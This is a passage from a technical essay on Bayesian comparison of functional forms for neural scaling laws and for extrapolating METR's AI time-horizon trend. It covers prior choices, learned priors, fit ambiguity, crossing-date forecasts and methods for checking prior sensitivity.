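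The priors generally had little effect on these predictions. For the four simpler forms, the image errors with MCMC are within about 6% of the best-fit errors, even though some of the priors were very strange as printed and could easily change a Bayes factor severalfold. On ColPret, however, MCMC cut the shifted form's error from 0.084 to 0.050. That form's prior allowed only curves that were already levelling off, which may have suited losses late in training.

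Lee and colleagues used a different kind of prior for the broken form. They wrote the form as a small neural network and gave every weight and offset a normal distribution centred on zero. The location of a break is then minus an offset divided by a weight. A ratio of two such normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails. If the fitted points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, each break has a prior probability of one sixth of lying beyond the largest point. An analyst could easily adopt this fraction without noticing, because it follows from the choice of coordinates.

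Data can't rule out a break beyond their range, so some MCMC draws will contain one. Lee and colleagues used the mean of the draws as the forecast, and a few draws with steep breaks can shift the mean a lot. This may explain the result on Caltech101, one of the image datasets, where the broken form's error rose from 0.091 with the best fit to 0.178 with MCMC and varied widely between runs. Running longer chains didn't help, which suggests that the main problem wasn't too few draws.

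### A prior learned from artificial curves

The neural network in the last row of the first results table learned from 1.6 million artificial curves of three kinds:

- downward curves without a break, drawn from the shifted form or the plateau form
- downward curves with one to three breaks, where each segment comes from one of those two forms
- curves that fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent

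With enough training, the network's predictions come close to those of Bayesian inference with the artificial curves as the prior. The network in effect averages over forms and numbers of breaks, so nobody has to compute the evidence for each. Predicting a new curve then takes a single pass through the network.

Lee and colleagues also trained networks on simpler priors to see which ingredients helped:

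| Prior | Images | Language and nanoGPT | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted form only | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.131 |
| Plateau form only | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.058 |
| Both forms | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| Both, with breaks | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| Both, with breaks and upward segments | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

Mixing the two forms beats either one alone on everything except double descent. Adding breaks helps on three of the four sets and leaves the error on language unchanged. Upward segments greatly improve the double-descent forecasts, but they raise the error on language from 0.015 to 0.019. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the language curves. The network assigns some probability to behaviour that these curves never show, which incurs the same kind of penalty that the Ockham factor imposes on the evidence.

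More surprisingly, the ranking of the plateau and shifted forms in the ColPret column reverses between best fits and learned priors. With best fits, the plateau form has an error of 0.041 and the shifted form 0.084. With the learned priors, the shifted form has the lower error, 0.035 against 0.075. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues randomly rescaled their artificial curves, which gives each form extra freedom. But changing the prior and the fitting method reduced the shifted form's error by a factor of 2.4, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the five fixed forms.

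### Where the artificial curves are cut

The learned prior rules out any further break after a downward stretch because of where Lee and colleagues split the artificial curves into visible and hidden parts. They split downward curves with breaks only within the last segment, and curves that fall, rise and fall again only within the second or third. Every upward stretch in the artificial curves also turned down again.

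The rule caused one clear failure among the double-descent forecasts that Lee and colleagues discuss. When they cut off a real curve during its first descent, the network predicted that the descent would continue, but the error rose.

The rule also makes the prior depend on where the data happen to end. Suppose a curve has a break at 5 million examples. Given data up to 1 million, the network forecasts no further breaks, but given data up to 10 million, it accommodates the break at 5 million and forecasts none beyond 10 million. No fixed prior over curves gives both forecasts, unless the point where the data end is itself evidence that no more breaks follow. Lee and colleagues correctly note that their training method permits any rule for splitting curves, but the resulting predictions can't be chained together, one point at a time, to give a valid marginal likelihood.

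### One form, many recommendations

Even when people agree on the form, different fits can lead to different decisions. The best-known example is the disagreement over how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that model size should grow faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from their work on the Chinchilla model that the two should grow at about the same rate. Their result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per model parameter.

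In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe how Besiroglu and colleagues tried in 2024 to reproduce one of the Chinchilla fits, using data recovered from a figure in the original paper. The published parameters fitted the recovered data poorly, and the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow because the optimiser had stopped too early. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that the recommended mix of data and parameters was fairly robust to such discrepancies.

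Other choices can change the recommendation more. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and refitted three sets of training runs in many different ways. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio for large compute budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. The recommended ratio therefore largely reflected the range of ratios in the data. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the recommendation substantially.

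The form also affected the results. Fitting Kaplan and colleagues' equation to the same runs consistently led to the recommendation to train on a single data point. Li and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the original paper leaves out details. Such omissions are common, as only 19 of the 51 papers came with analysis code and only 28 described how they fitted the curve.

Their experiments with starting values are especially relevant to a Bayesian because the starting point acted as an undeclared prior. The usual procedure starts an optimiser from a grid of parameter values and keeps the best result. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting from the published parameters gave almost exactly the published law, although a full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

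### Fits that are almost equally good

A better optimiser often won't solve this problem, because the best fit is not clearly better than the rest. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, and Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the size of this effect for scaling laws.

The first example was artificial and was meant to be ambiguous. It consisted of ten points drawn from a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at a break, with 2% noise added. Two of the fits of a power law with a floor to these points had fitting losses within 0.12% of each other. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these two fits differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

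The gap in predicted loss is much smaller. All fits within 1% of the optimum predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale. When the curve is flat, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute.

To be sure they had found the whole range, Mlodozeniec and Frei changed the parametrisation so that raising any parameter raises every fitted prediction. The predictions at the lowest and highest corners of a box of parameter values then bound all the predictions inside it. Their search divides the parameter space into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that can't contain a good enough fit.

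However, the guarantee covers only one form, and the form used here, a power law with a floor, is wrong. The formula for the true curve gives a loss of 0.045 at the distant scale, well below the entire range of near-optimal predictions. The misfit was already detectable from the fitted data, since the reported fitting loss corresponds to an average miss of about 6%, compared with noise of 2%. If the analyst knew the size of the noise, the likelihood of the ten points would be more than 10¹⁵ times as high under the true broken curve as under any of these fits. The analyst would have rejected the power law with a floor after comparing it with other forms, but could not have found the problem by comparing its near-optimal fits with one another.

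Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They searched for other fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When the most extreme of these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

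These figures partly reflect poor optimisation. The standard fits had losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so a better optimiser would give a stricter threshold and exclude some of the extreme curves. However, the search was less thorough than in the artificial example and may have missed even more extreme ones. The extent of the real ambiguity is therefore uncertain, but an analyst following the standard procedure would see no sign of it.

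A Bayesian fit averages over all of these curves instead of picking one, so its forecast is wide when the curves disagree. But where the data can't distinguish two curves, their relative weights come from the prior.

### Past the largest run

Some held-out tests extrapolate a long way. The Delphi suite, one of the four real datasets, has seven large runs that its developers kept out of the fit, with up to 300 times the compute of the fitted runs. Caballero and colleagues report one accurate extrapolation over a factor of more than 100,000. But every such test uses models that have already been trained, so a break beyond the largest run affects neither the held-out scores nor the marginal likelihood.

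In the tests by Caballero and colleagues, the fitted points nearly always include the region around at least one break. Good scores on these tests show that the broken form can continue a segment that has already begun, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether it can predict the next break. The addition task suggests that it often can't, because the fit there required runs from beyond the break.

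A held-out error is also hard to extrapolate to a larger scale, because its growth depends on its cause. Suppose a forecast misses the loss by 2% at ten times the fitted scale. If the cause is a slightly wrong exponent, the error grows to about 6% at 1,000 times the fitted scale. With an exponent of 0.05, a 6% error in loss is equivalent to a factor of 3.3 in compute. If the curve instead bends at 50 times the fitted scale, the later error can't be estimated from the 2% error.

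An average over many curves also applies to a new curve only if that curve resembles the old ones, and most published evidence comes from small models. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, of which only 13 involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters, and found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extended. An analyst forecasting a run 1,000 times larger than any in the data can use held-out scores to choose a form for the first factor of 10 or perhaps 100, but has to rely on a prior for the probability of a break beyond that.

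## From comparison to forecast: how much comes from the form and how much from the data

Researchers can test the forms on hundreds of finished training curves, but they have only one record of time horizons, and it is still growing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on LessWrong in early 2026, fits four forms to that record and gives forecast dates for three of them. We can use those dates to calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of form.

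### One model for the tasks and the trend

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a line through the horizons. The reanalysis does both at once, using item response theory, a method for scoring exams. A student's raw score depends on which questions the exam happened to include, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

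$$P(\text{model } m \text{ solves task } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

where θ_m is the model's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty and a_i sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Two more assumptions bring in human time t_i and release date x_m:

$$b_i \sim N(\alpha + \kappa \log t_i,\; \sigma_b^2), \qquad \theta_m \sim N(f(x_m),\; \sigma_\theta^2).$$

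Tasks of the same length can therefore differ a lot in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Models released on the same day can also differ in ability.

The four fits differ only in the trend f, which is linear (two parameters), quadratic (three), a power law in time (three) or saturating (four). A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The fitted doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

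### Why the fits tie

The reanalysis compares the four fits by ELPD-LOO (expected log predictive density under leave-one-out). This score estimates the log probability a model gives each observation when fitted to all the others, summed over the observations. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.067 for all four.

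An ELPD-LOO gap of 6 has to be judged against its sampling error, whereas a log Bayes factor of 6 would be decisive, since e⁶ is about 400. The reanalysis gives a standard error for each form's score, but ranking two forms requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose there are 3,000 observations and the difference in log score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across them (invented figures). The total difference then has a standard error of 0.1 × √3,000, or about 5.5, so a gap of 6 would barely exceed one standard error.

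The score is also a weak test of the trend. If the analyst leaves out one of GPT-5.2's results, the model's results on the other tasks still determine its ability almost completely, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. The four forms could score about the same even if one described the trend much better. A stronger test would leave out every result from the newest models.

Korenblit later fitted a broken trend whose slope rises almost eightfold at the break, from 0.41 to 3.14, yet the trend fits about as well as a straight line. The same kind of score is much more decisive when each observation bears directly on the question, as it did when Korenblit compared three distributions for the variation in human completion times. Student's t, which has heavy tails, scored 67 points above the lognormal and 122 above the Weibull, which the reanalysis had suggested trying.

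The reanalysis included no prior sensitivity analysis, as its author acknowledges. AI coding tools chose the priors, which the author thought looked reasonable and didn't expect to matter much, given the amount of data. That expectation is probably right for the abilities and difficulties, which thousands of attempts help to determine. It is less convincing for the shape of the trend, which depends on about 15 models. In the finite-date form, for instance, the posterior for the date did not move from the prior.

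The power-law fit gives a little more information about shape, because the posterior favoured exponents above p = 1, the linear case. A Savage-Dickey ratio would give a Bayes factor between the linear and power-law forms, but it would depend on the prior on p, and the author didn't vary that prior.

### The crossing dates

The forms diverge quickly after the last data point. The table gives the mean dates at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The reanalysis takes the 125-year figure from the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI could automate coding.

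| Trend | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The post doesn't define how many hours are in a month. METR (2026) uses 167 working hours, whereas a calendar month has about 730. If we run the linear trend backwards from September 2028, the horizon in December 2025 is about 50 minutes with working months and 216 minutes with calendar months. METR had measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the author probably meant calendar months. Using working months would bring the linear dates forward by about nine months.

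### Splitting the variance

Let D be the crossing date, w_k the weight on form k, and μ_k and σ_k the mean and standard deviation of the date under that form. The variance of the combined forecast is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where μ̄ is the weighted average date. The first sum is the uncertainty within the forms, and the second is the disagreement between them.

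If the dates are roughly normal, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. The linear trend's 14-month interval for the one-month horizon then gives a standard deviation of 3.6 months. With equal weights on the three forms, the variances in months squared are:

| | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Within forms | 20.8 | 111 |
| Between forms | 18.7 | 180 |
| Share due to the form | 47% | 62% |

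Nearly all of the disagreement is between the linear trend and the other two. With equal weights on the quadratic and power-law trends alone, the form accounts for only 4% of the variance at one month and 6% at 125 years. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether growth is accelerating than on the exact formula for the acceleration. Equal weights on all three trends put two thirds of the probability on acceleration. Splitting the probability evenly between steady growth and acceleration raises the shares due to the form to 53% and 68%.

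These percentages are rough. The 125-year intervals have a longer tail towards late dates. The author also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats human completion times as known exactly. If the true standard deviations within each form were 1.5 times as large, the form's share would fall to 29% at one month and 42% at 125 years.

A single parameter can also matter as much as the choice of form. METR points out that one parameter of the AI Futures model, which sets how much faster each doubling is than the last, can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. As a simplified example, suppose a horizon starts at 4 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching 125 working years takes about 16 doublings.

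| Change in the length of each successive doubling | Time to 125 working years |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.7 years |
| 5% shorter | 3.7 years |
| No change | 5.3 years |
| 5% longer | 7.8 years |

An analyst counts this spread as "within" a form if the list has one form with a free parameter, and as "between" forms if it has several forms that each fix the parameter at a different value. The total uncertainty can be the same either way, so a small between-form share doesn't mean that the data determined the forecast.

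### A form that may never cross

The split leaves out the saturating trend because that trend almost never reaches even the one-month horizon. A curve that never reaches the horizon has no crossing date, so the mean and variance of that date are undefined. Leaving the form out avoids this problem but adds an unstated assumption that the horizon will be reached.

The solution is to forecast the probability of crossing by a fixed date T:

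$$P(D \le T) = \sum_k w_k\,P(D \le T \mid M_k).$$

The table uses the same normal approximation and counts the saturating trend's chance of crossing as zero.

| Event | Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Average of three | Average with saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month by end of 2028 | 84% | over 99% | 99% | 94% | 71% |
| 125 years by end of 2030 | under 1% | 87% | 70% | 52% | 39% |

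The average across all four forms can't exceed 75%, however distant the date, because one quarter of the weight is on a form that stays below the threshold. An analyst who thinks 25% is too much weight for a plateau should change it.

Adding the saturating trend also changes how much of the uncertainty comes from the form. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and this variance splits in the same way. For the event of reaching a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, the form accounts for about 10% of the variance without the saturating trend and 82% with it.

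The ceiling should also get its own prior. The single sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), using minutes as the unit, has a ceiling of a few hours. A saturating trend with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would still cross the one-month line, so the plateau's zero probability of crossing comes partly from the prior on its height.

### Disagreement about the level

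The comments on the reanalysis were mostly about its other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The author defines the "typical" 80% horizon as the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon as the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a random task of that length. Because the success curve is S-shaped, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the marginal horizon is 0.8 minutes and the typical one is 21, while METR's original estimate was about 15.

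The post originally treated METR's figure as a typical horizon. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, and Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, disagreed. They argued that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the figure should be close to a marginal horizon. The post's author conceded that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

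Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. The reanalysis put the marginal horizon of one such model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 minutes, against METR's 42. The two Bayesian models therefore differ by more than a factor of ten. Barry attributes the gap to the reanalysis using a single spread σ_b for all tasks, including those for which METR had only a guess at the human time. Errors in these guesses then look like real differences in difficulty and shorten the 80% horizon. He recalls hearing that, for tasks with both a guess and a measured time, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of 3 of the measured time. The author agreed that this could explain the gap, and called estimates of the 80% horizon "very prior-driven".

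The choice of trend shifts the forecast date more than even a large disagreement about the level does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two 80% horizons differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, this is a delay of 20 months, which is also the gap between the typical and marginal dates in the linear forecast. Switching from the quadratic to the linear trend delays the marginal 125-year date by 44 months, from December 2030 to August 2034.

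In an example from the post, someone gives equal weight to the quadratic and power-law trends. Their mean date for an 80% horizon of 125 years is April 2031 under the marginal definition and June 2030 under the typical one. Giving the linear trend half of the weight would move the marginal date to December 2032, a delay about twice as long as the gap between the two definitions.

The choice of tasks can change the horizon's estimated growth rate as well as its level. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. At METR's estimated doubling times since 2023, this would take 57 months on the original task suite and 45 months on the newer one. The reanalysis uses only the newer suite for its main forecasts, so its intervals don't include this difference. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. When it excluded the publicly available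 tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Defining the horizon differently might even change the shape of the trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another reanalysis, uses AIC and theoretical arguments to conclude that horizons measured relative to human performance are probably growing hyperbolically, towards infinity at a finite date. It accepts that METR's own measure, which requires the same success rate at every length, is probably growing exponentially. These conclusions are compatible because they are about different quantities, but a crossing date forecast for one quantity doesn't apply to the other.

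### Averaging over the forms

Equal weights are only a convention, and Bayesian model averaging replaces them with the posterior model probabilities. The reanalysis doesn't report the evidence for its forms, so this section uses a variant of the invented curvature example. The estimated curvature q is again 2.5 standard errors from zero, but it is now 0.25 doublings per year squared, with a standard error of 0.1. This is close to the quadratic forecast above, whose dates imply a q of about 0.27. The data are spread evenly from t = -1.5 to t = 1.5 years, and the forecast is for t = 4, 2.5 years after the last point.

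If we fit a straight line to a trend with curvature q, the line absorbs the average of qt² over the data, which is 0.75q. The curved forecast therefore exceeds the straight one by

$$q\,(t^2 - 0.75)$$

doublings. The difference is 0.4 doublings at the last data point, 1.4 a year later and 3.8 at year 4. A gap in the horizon of only 30% within the data has become a factor of 14.

The weight on the curved form depends on r, the width of the prior on q in standard errors:

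| | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior on q | 1 | 10 |
| Posterior probability of curvature | 69% | 19% |
| Doublings added if the trend is curved | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Doublings added on average | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Same, as a factor in the horizon | 6 | 1.6 |

Two analysts with the same data and nearly the same pair of curves would give average forecasts that differ by almost a factor of four.

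A single average forecast hides how much the two forms disagree. If the straight trend predicts 100 hours at year 4, the curved one predicts about 1,400, which is 14 times as long. With the narrower prior, their average is about 600 hours when taken in doublings and 970 when taken in hours. The probability of passing a given level doesn't depend on which scale is used for averaging. After allowing for the uncertainty in each fitted curve, the chance of a horizon above 500 hours is about 57% with the narrower prior and 15% with the wider one. A forecaster should report probabilities like these along with each form's forecast.

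### How fast new data separate the forms

For n measurements spread evenly over S years, each with an error of σ doublings, the standard errors of the growth rate at the middle of the record and of the curvature are

$$s_g \approx \frac{3.5\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,S}, \qquad s_q \approx \frac{13.4\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,S^2}.$$

With a fixed number of points, doubling the time span halves the error in the growth rate and cuts the error in the curvature to a quarter. Halving s_q over the same time span would take four times as many models.

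Shortening the record increases the errors in both the slope and the curvature. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reanalysed the trend on a subset of METR's tasks. In a discussion of it, one commenter notes that using only the private tasks leaves the two years since GPT-4, a third of the original span. This makes the error in the slope three times as large. Having only 32 tasks instead of 170 multiplies that error by another 2.3, for a total factor of 6.9. By the formula above, the shorter span alone would make the error in the curvature nine times as large, and having fewer tasks would raise the total factor to about 21.

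The formula also explains why the forms in the reanalysis tie. The newer METR data cover about 15 models over 2.75 years. If σ is half a doubling, s_q is 0.23, so a true curvature of 0.25 is only about one standard error from zero. The next table shows longer records, assuming that new models arrive at the same rate, the estimate stays at exactly 0.25, and the prior odds are again even.

| Data up to | Standard error of q | Probability of curvature, prior width 1 | Probability of curvature, prior width 10 |
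|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 0.23 | 28% | 4% |
| December 2026 | 0.11 | 63% | 15% |
| December 2027 | 0.06 | over 99% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, the choice of prior would still determine which form the comparison favours at the end of 2026 but would hardly matter a year later. The actual estimate will also vary randomly by about one standard error, which at the end of 2026 could easily reverse the result under the narrower prior.

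A straight trend would take longer to establish than a bend. If the estimated curvature is exactly zero, the Bayes factor for the straight trend is about r, so it grows only in proportion to the precision of the estimate, whereas evidence for a bend grows exponentially with the square of the precision. If the trend is straight, curvature would still have a probability of about 6% by December 2027 under the narrower prior.

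Measurement is the main obstacle to this timetable. In a rough reconstruction from the published dates, with both trends starting from 3.6 hours in December 2025, the linear forecast reaches about 25 hours by the end of 2026 and the quadratic forecast about 50. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite stops being reliable at 16 hours, so results from new models can't be used to tell which forecast is more accurate unless METR also has longer tasks with well-measured human times.

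Models released soon after the reanalysis are little help in choosing between the linear and quadratic trends. In the same reconstruction, the linear trend predicts a horizon of 5.0 hours for February 2026, and the quadratic predicts 5.4. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. Both forecasts miss by nearly the same factor, so the estimate provides evidence about the level or the growth rate, but hardly any about the curvature.

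### Do fitted curves stay put?

Benchmarks with thousands of results allow a more direct check of whether a fitted curve still holds for new models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the scores that models reach after post-training, the tuning that follows the initial training on text. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. They fitted this boundary with a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute.

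The boundary was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the following three months, for three successive pairs of periods. On four benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100%. A boundary that was far too high could miss by only 2 points, while one that missed by 2 points in the other direction would have twice as many models above it as intended. But Zhang and colleagues also report a score that penalises boundaries for being too high, and that score was stable on the same four benchmarks.

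The boundary moved on difficult mathematics problems, where newer models scored above it more often than intended. In a separate analysis based on model size and date, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. A sigmoid may well have described mathematics scores at each date, but its parameters changed as training methods improved. A forecaster who chose the right form but kept the old parameters would still have been badly wrong.

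A later test used 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard. The old boundaries mostly held, though mathematics was again the main exception. The improvement there was concentrated among models trained with the most compute.

The quarterly tests provide little evidence about which form to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues scored new models only within the range of compute that the fitted models covered, and in that range a much more flexible curve had almost the same average loss as the sigmoid (0.00492 against 0.00493).

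## Checking robustness and reporting the result

An analyst can check a comparison of forms in roughly increasing order of effort, starting before fitting anything. The curvature example illustrates most of the checks. In that example, the data give q = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, and the analyst puts a normal prior on q, centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The ratio r is τ divided by the standard error.

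### Plotting the prior

The first check is to draw a hundred or more sets of parameters from the prior and plot the curves over the observed period and a few years beyond it. Suppose the horizon is 4 hours today and is doubling three times a year. Two years from now it will have doubled 6 + 4q times. With τ = 2, the middle 68% of the curves end between 1 hour and about 65,500 hours, and 23% end below today's 4 hours. The best available model doesn't get worse, so the analyst would reject almost a quarter of these curves. With τ = 1 the share falls to 7%, and with τ = 0.6 to under 1%. This is a good reason to prefer τ below 2, and it doesn't depend on the estimate of q.

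The plot has to use joint draws. Gelman and colleagues warn that priors that look sensible one parameter at a time can combine into a joint prior nobody believes, and that this gets worse as the number of parameters grows. The warning is relevant to a broken form with three breaks, which has twelve parameters.

A plot of curves drawn from the prior can easily miss rare, absurd values. A half-Cauchy prior, a common heavy-tailed choice for the size of an error, exceeds 50 times its scale about 1.3% of the time, so a plot of 20 curves would contain no such draw almost four times out of five. Two plausible priors can also look the same on a plot when their evidence differs by a factor of two, so the analyst also needs to calculate how the result depends on the prior's width.

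### Sweeping the width and looking for the flip

A sweep repeats the comparison over a range of prior widths τ and plots the Bayes factor against τ. In the curvature example, the curve rises from 1 to a peak of 5.5, then drops back below 1 once τ passes about 4.5. If the analyst can defend widths from 0.2 to 1, the Bayes factor for curvature is between 3.4 and 5.5, and reporting that range is much better than reporting a single value. The result is bad if the curve crosses 1 inside the defended range, because which form is favoured then depends on the width chosen.

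When a form has two extra parameters, such as the date of a break and the change in slope, the Bayes factor curve becomes a surface. Everett (2021), in *Quantifying the Quark-Gluon Plasma*, interpolated such a surface when studying how a choice between physical models depended on the priors.

The method of computing the evidence can distort a prior sweep. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give an example in which the data depend on the sine of a parameter. Widening the prior adds good solutions as fast as bad ones, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. Laplace's method approximates the posterior around only one peak, so its estimate keeps falling. A break date with several possible locations could produce the same false sensitivity to the prior.

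The reverse question is which prior would change the winner, and whether anyone might hold it. A width above 4.5 is only one way to get there:

- With τ = 1, the straight trend wins if the prior is centred below about −1.3. A growth rate of 3 doublings a year would then typically fall to zero in little more than a year.
- With τ = 1 and the centre at zero, the Bayes factor is 4.0, so an analyst who began more than 80% sure of a straight trend would still favour it.

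Of these, strong initial confidence in a straight trend is by far the most plausible, so a reader is more likely to reject the conclusion because of the prior odds than because of the prior on q.

Whatever the prior on q, the Bayes factor for curvature also can't exceed 22.8 here, because, as Llorente and colleagues show, the evidence can't exceed the highest likelihood. Someone who starts more than 96% sure of a straight trend will therefore still favour it after the analysis. If she sees this beforehand, she doesn't need to argue about τ.

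### Changing coordinates

If an analyst refits a form in other coordinates and transforms the prior correctly, the evidence must stay the same. Any change beyond numerical error means a mistake in the code or a poor approximation. One mistake that is easy to overlook is leaving out the derivative in the change-of-variables rule. When a growth rate of three doublings a year is converted to a doubling time, this omission changes the prior density by a factor of only 1.3 if the doubling time is in months, but by about 41 if it is in days. Laplace's method can fail this test even when the code is right because, as Lotfi and colleagues note, its estimate changes under a nonlinear change of coordinates.

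The second test is to set a new default prior in the new coordinates, such as one that is flat in growth rate instead of doubling time. The evidence may change this time, and the analyst checks by how much. In the earlier example of a loss curve with a floor, switching from a uniform to a log-uniform prior changed the winner. When that happens, neither default is good enough, and the analyst has to work out what she believes about the floor. Agreement between two defaults is only mildly reassuring, because both can share the same unreasonable limits.

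### Power-scaling the prior

Refitting a slow model dozens of times can take days. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, describe a cheaper check that reuses the draws from a single fit. It raises the prior density to a power α slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens the prior. For a normal prior, α = 2 shrinks the standard deviation to 71% of its original value. Instead of refitting, the analyst gives each posterior draw θ a weight of

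$$w = g(\theta)^{\alpha - 1}$$

and looks at how far the weighted posterior has moved. Doing the same with the likelihood imitates having more data or less. The diagnostic measures the distance between the original and weighted posteriors per doubling of α, and Kallioinen and colleagues treat 0.05 as the threshold for sensitivity. For a normal posterior this corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations.

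If a parameter's posterior is sensitive only to the likelihood, the data dominate. If it is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the prior and the data probably conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information about that parameter, as one would expect for a distant ceiling or the date in a finite-date form.

In one case study, a model predicted body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same prior on every coefficient. The diagnostic flagged the coefficient for wrist size. Wrist sizes vary far less than abdomen sizes, so the shared prior was unintentionally tight for that coefficient, and rescaling the prior changed the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. An analyst who puts the same prior on the coefficients for model size and data could make the same mistake.

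The diagnostic tests the posterior, so it can miss the problems that affect a Bayes factor. The table shows the effect of α = 2 in the curvature example.

| r | Shift in posterior mean, in standard deviations | Bayes factor for curvature, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.2 → 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.23 → 0.32 |

Power-scaling would raise a warning at r = 1, where the Bayes factor is reasonable, but not at r = 100, where the width of the prior has reversed the result. The same weights are more useful for calculating how much the evidence changes. Their average over the posterior draws, divided by the integral of g(θ)^α, is the factor by which it changes. At r = 10 this factor is 1.37, which raises the Bayes factor from 2.2 to 3.0.

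A flat prior raised to any power is still flat, so the check can't detect sensitivity to its limits. The result also depends on the coordinates. A prior that is flat in doubling time passes automatically, but the same prior written in terms of the growth rate g is proportional to 1/g², and raising it to the power α = 2 gives 1/g⁴. The check is also local. When Kallioinen and colleagues tried a deliberately unreasonable prior on the variation between patients in a drug trial, the check flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, although these had changed too. They also caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

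### Simulated data

The next check is whether the whole procedure can recover a known answer. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) did this in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* for a small psychology experiment on response times. They chose at random between a model with an effect and one without, drew its parameters from the prior, simulated data and computed the Bayes factor by bridge sampling. They repeated this 500 times. If the computation is right, the average posterior probability of an effect must equal the prior probability, which was 50%, and they got 49.9%.

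The simulations also showed that an experiment of that size would give the true model an average posterior probability of only 72% or 73%. In one of the 500 runs, bridge sampling didn't converge and so returned a negative Bayes factor, which is impossible.

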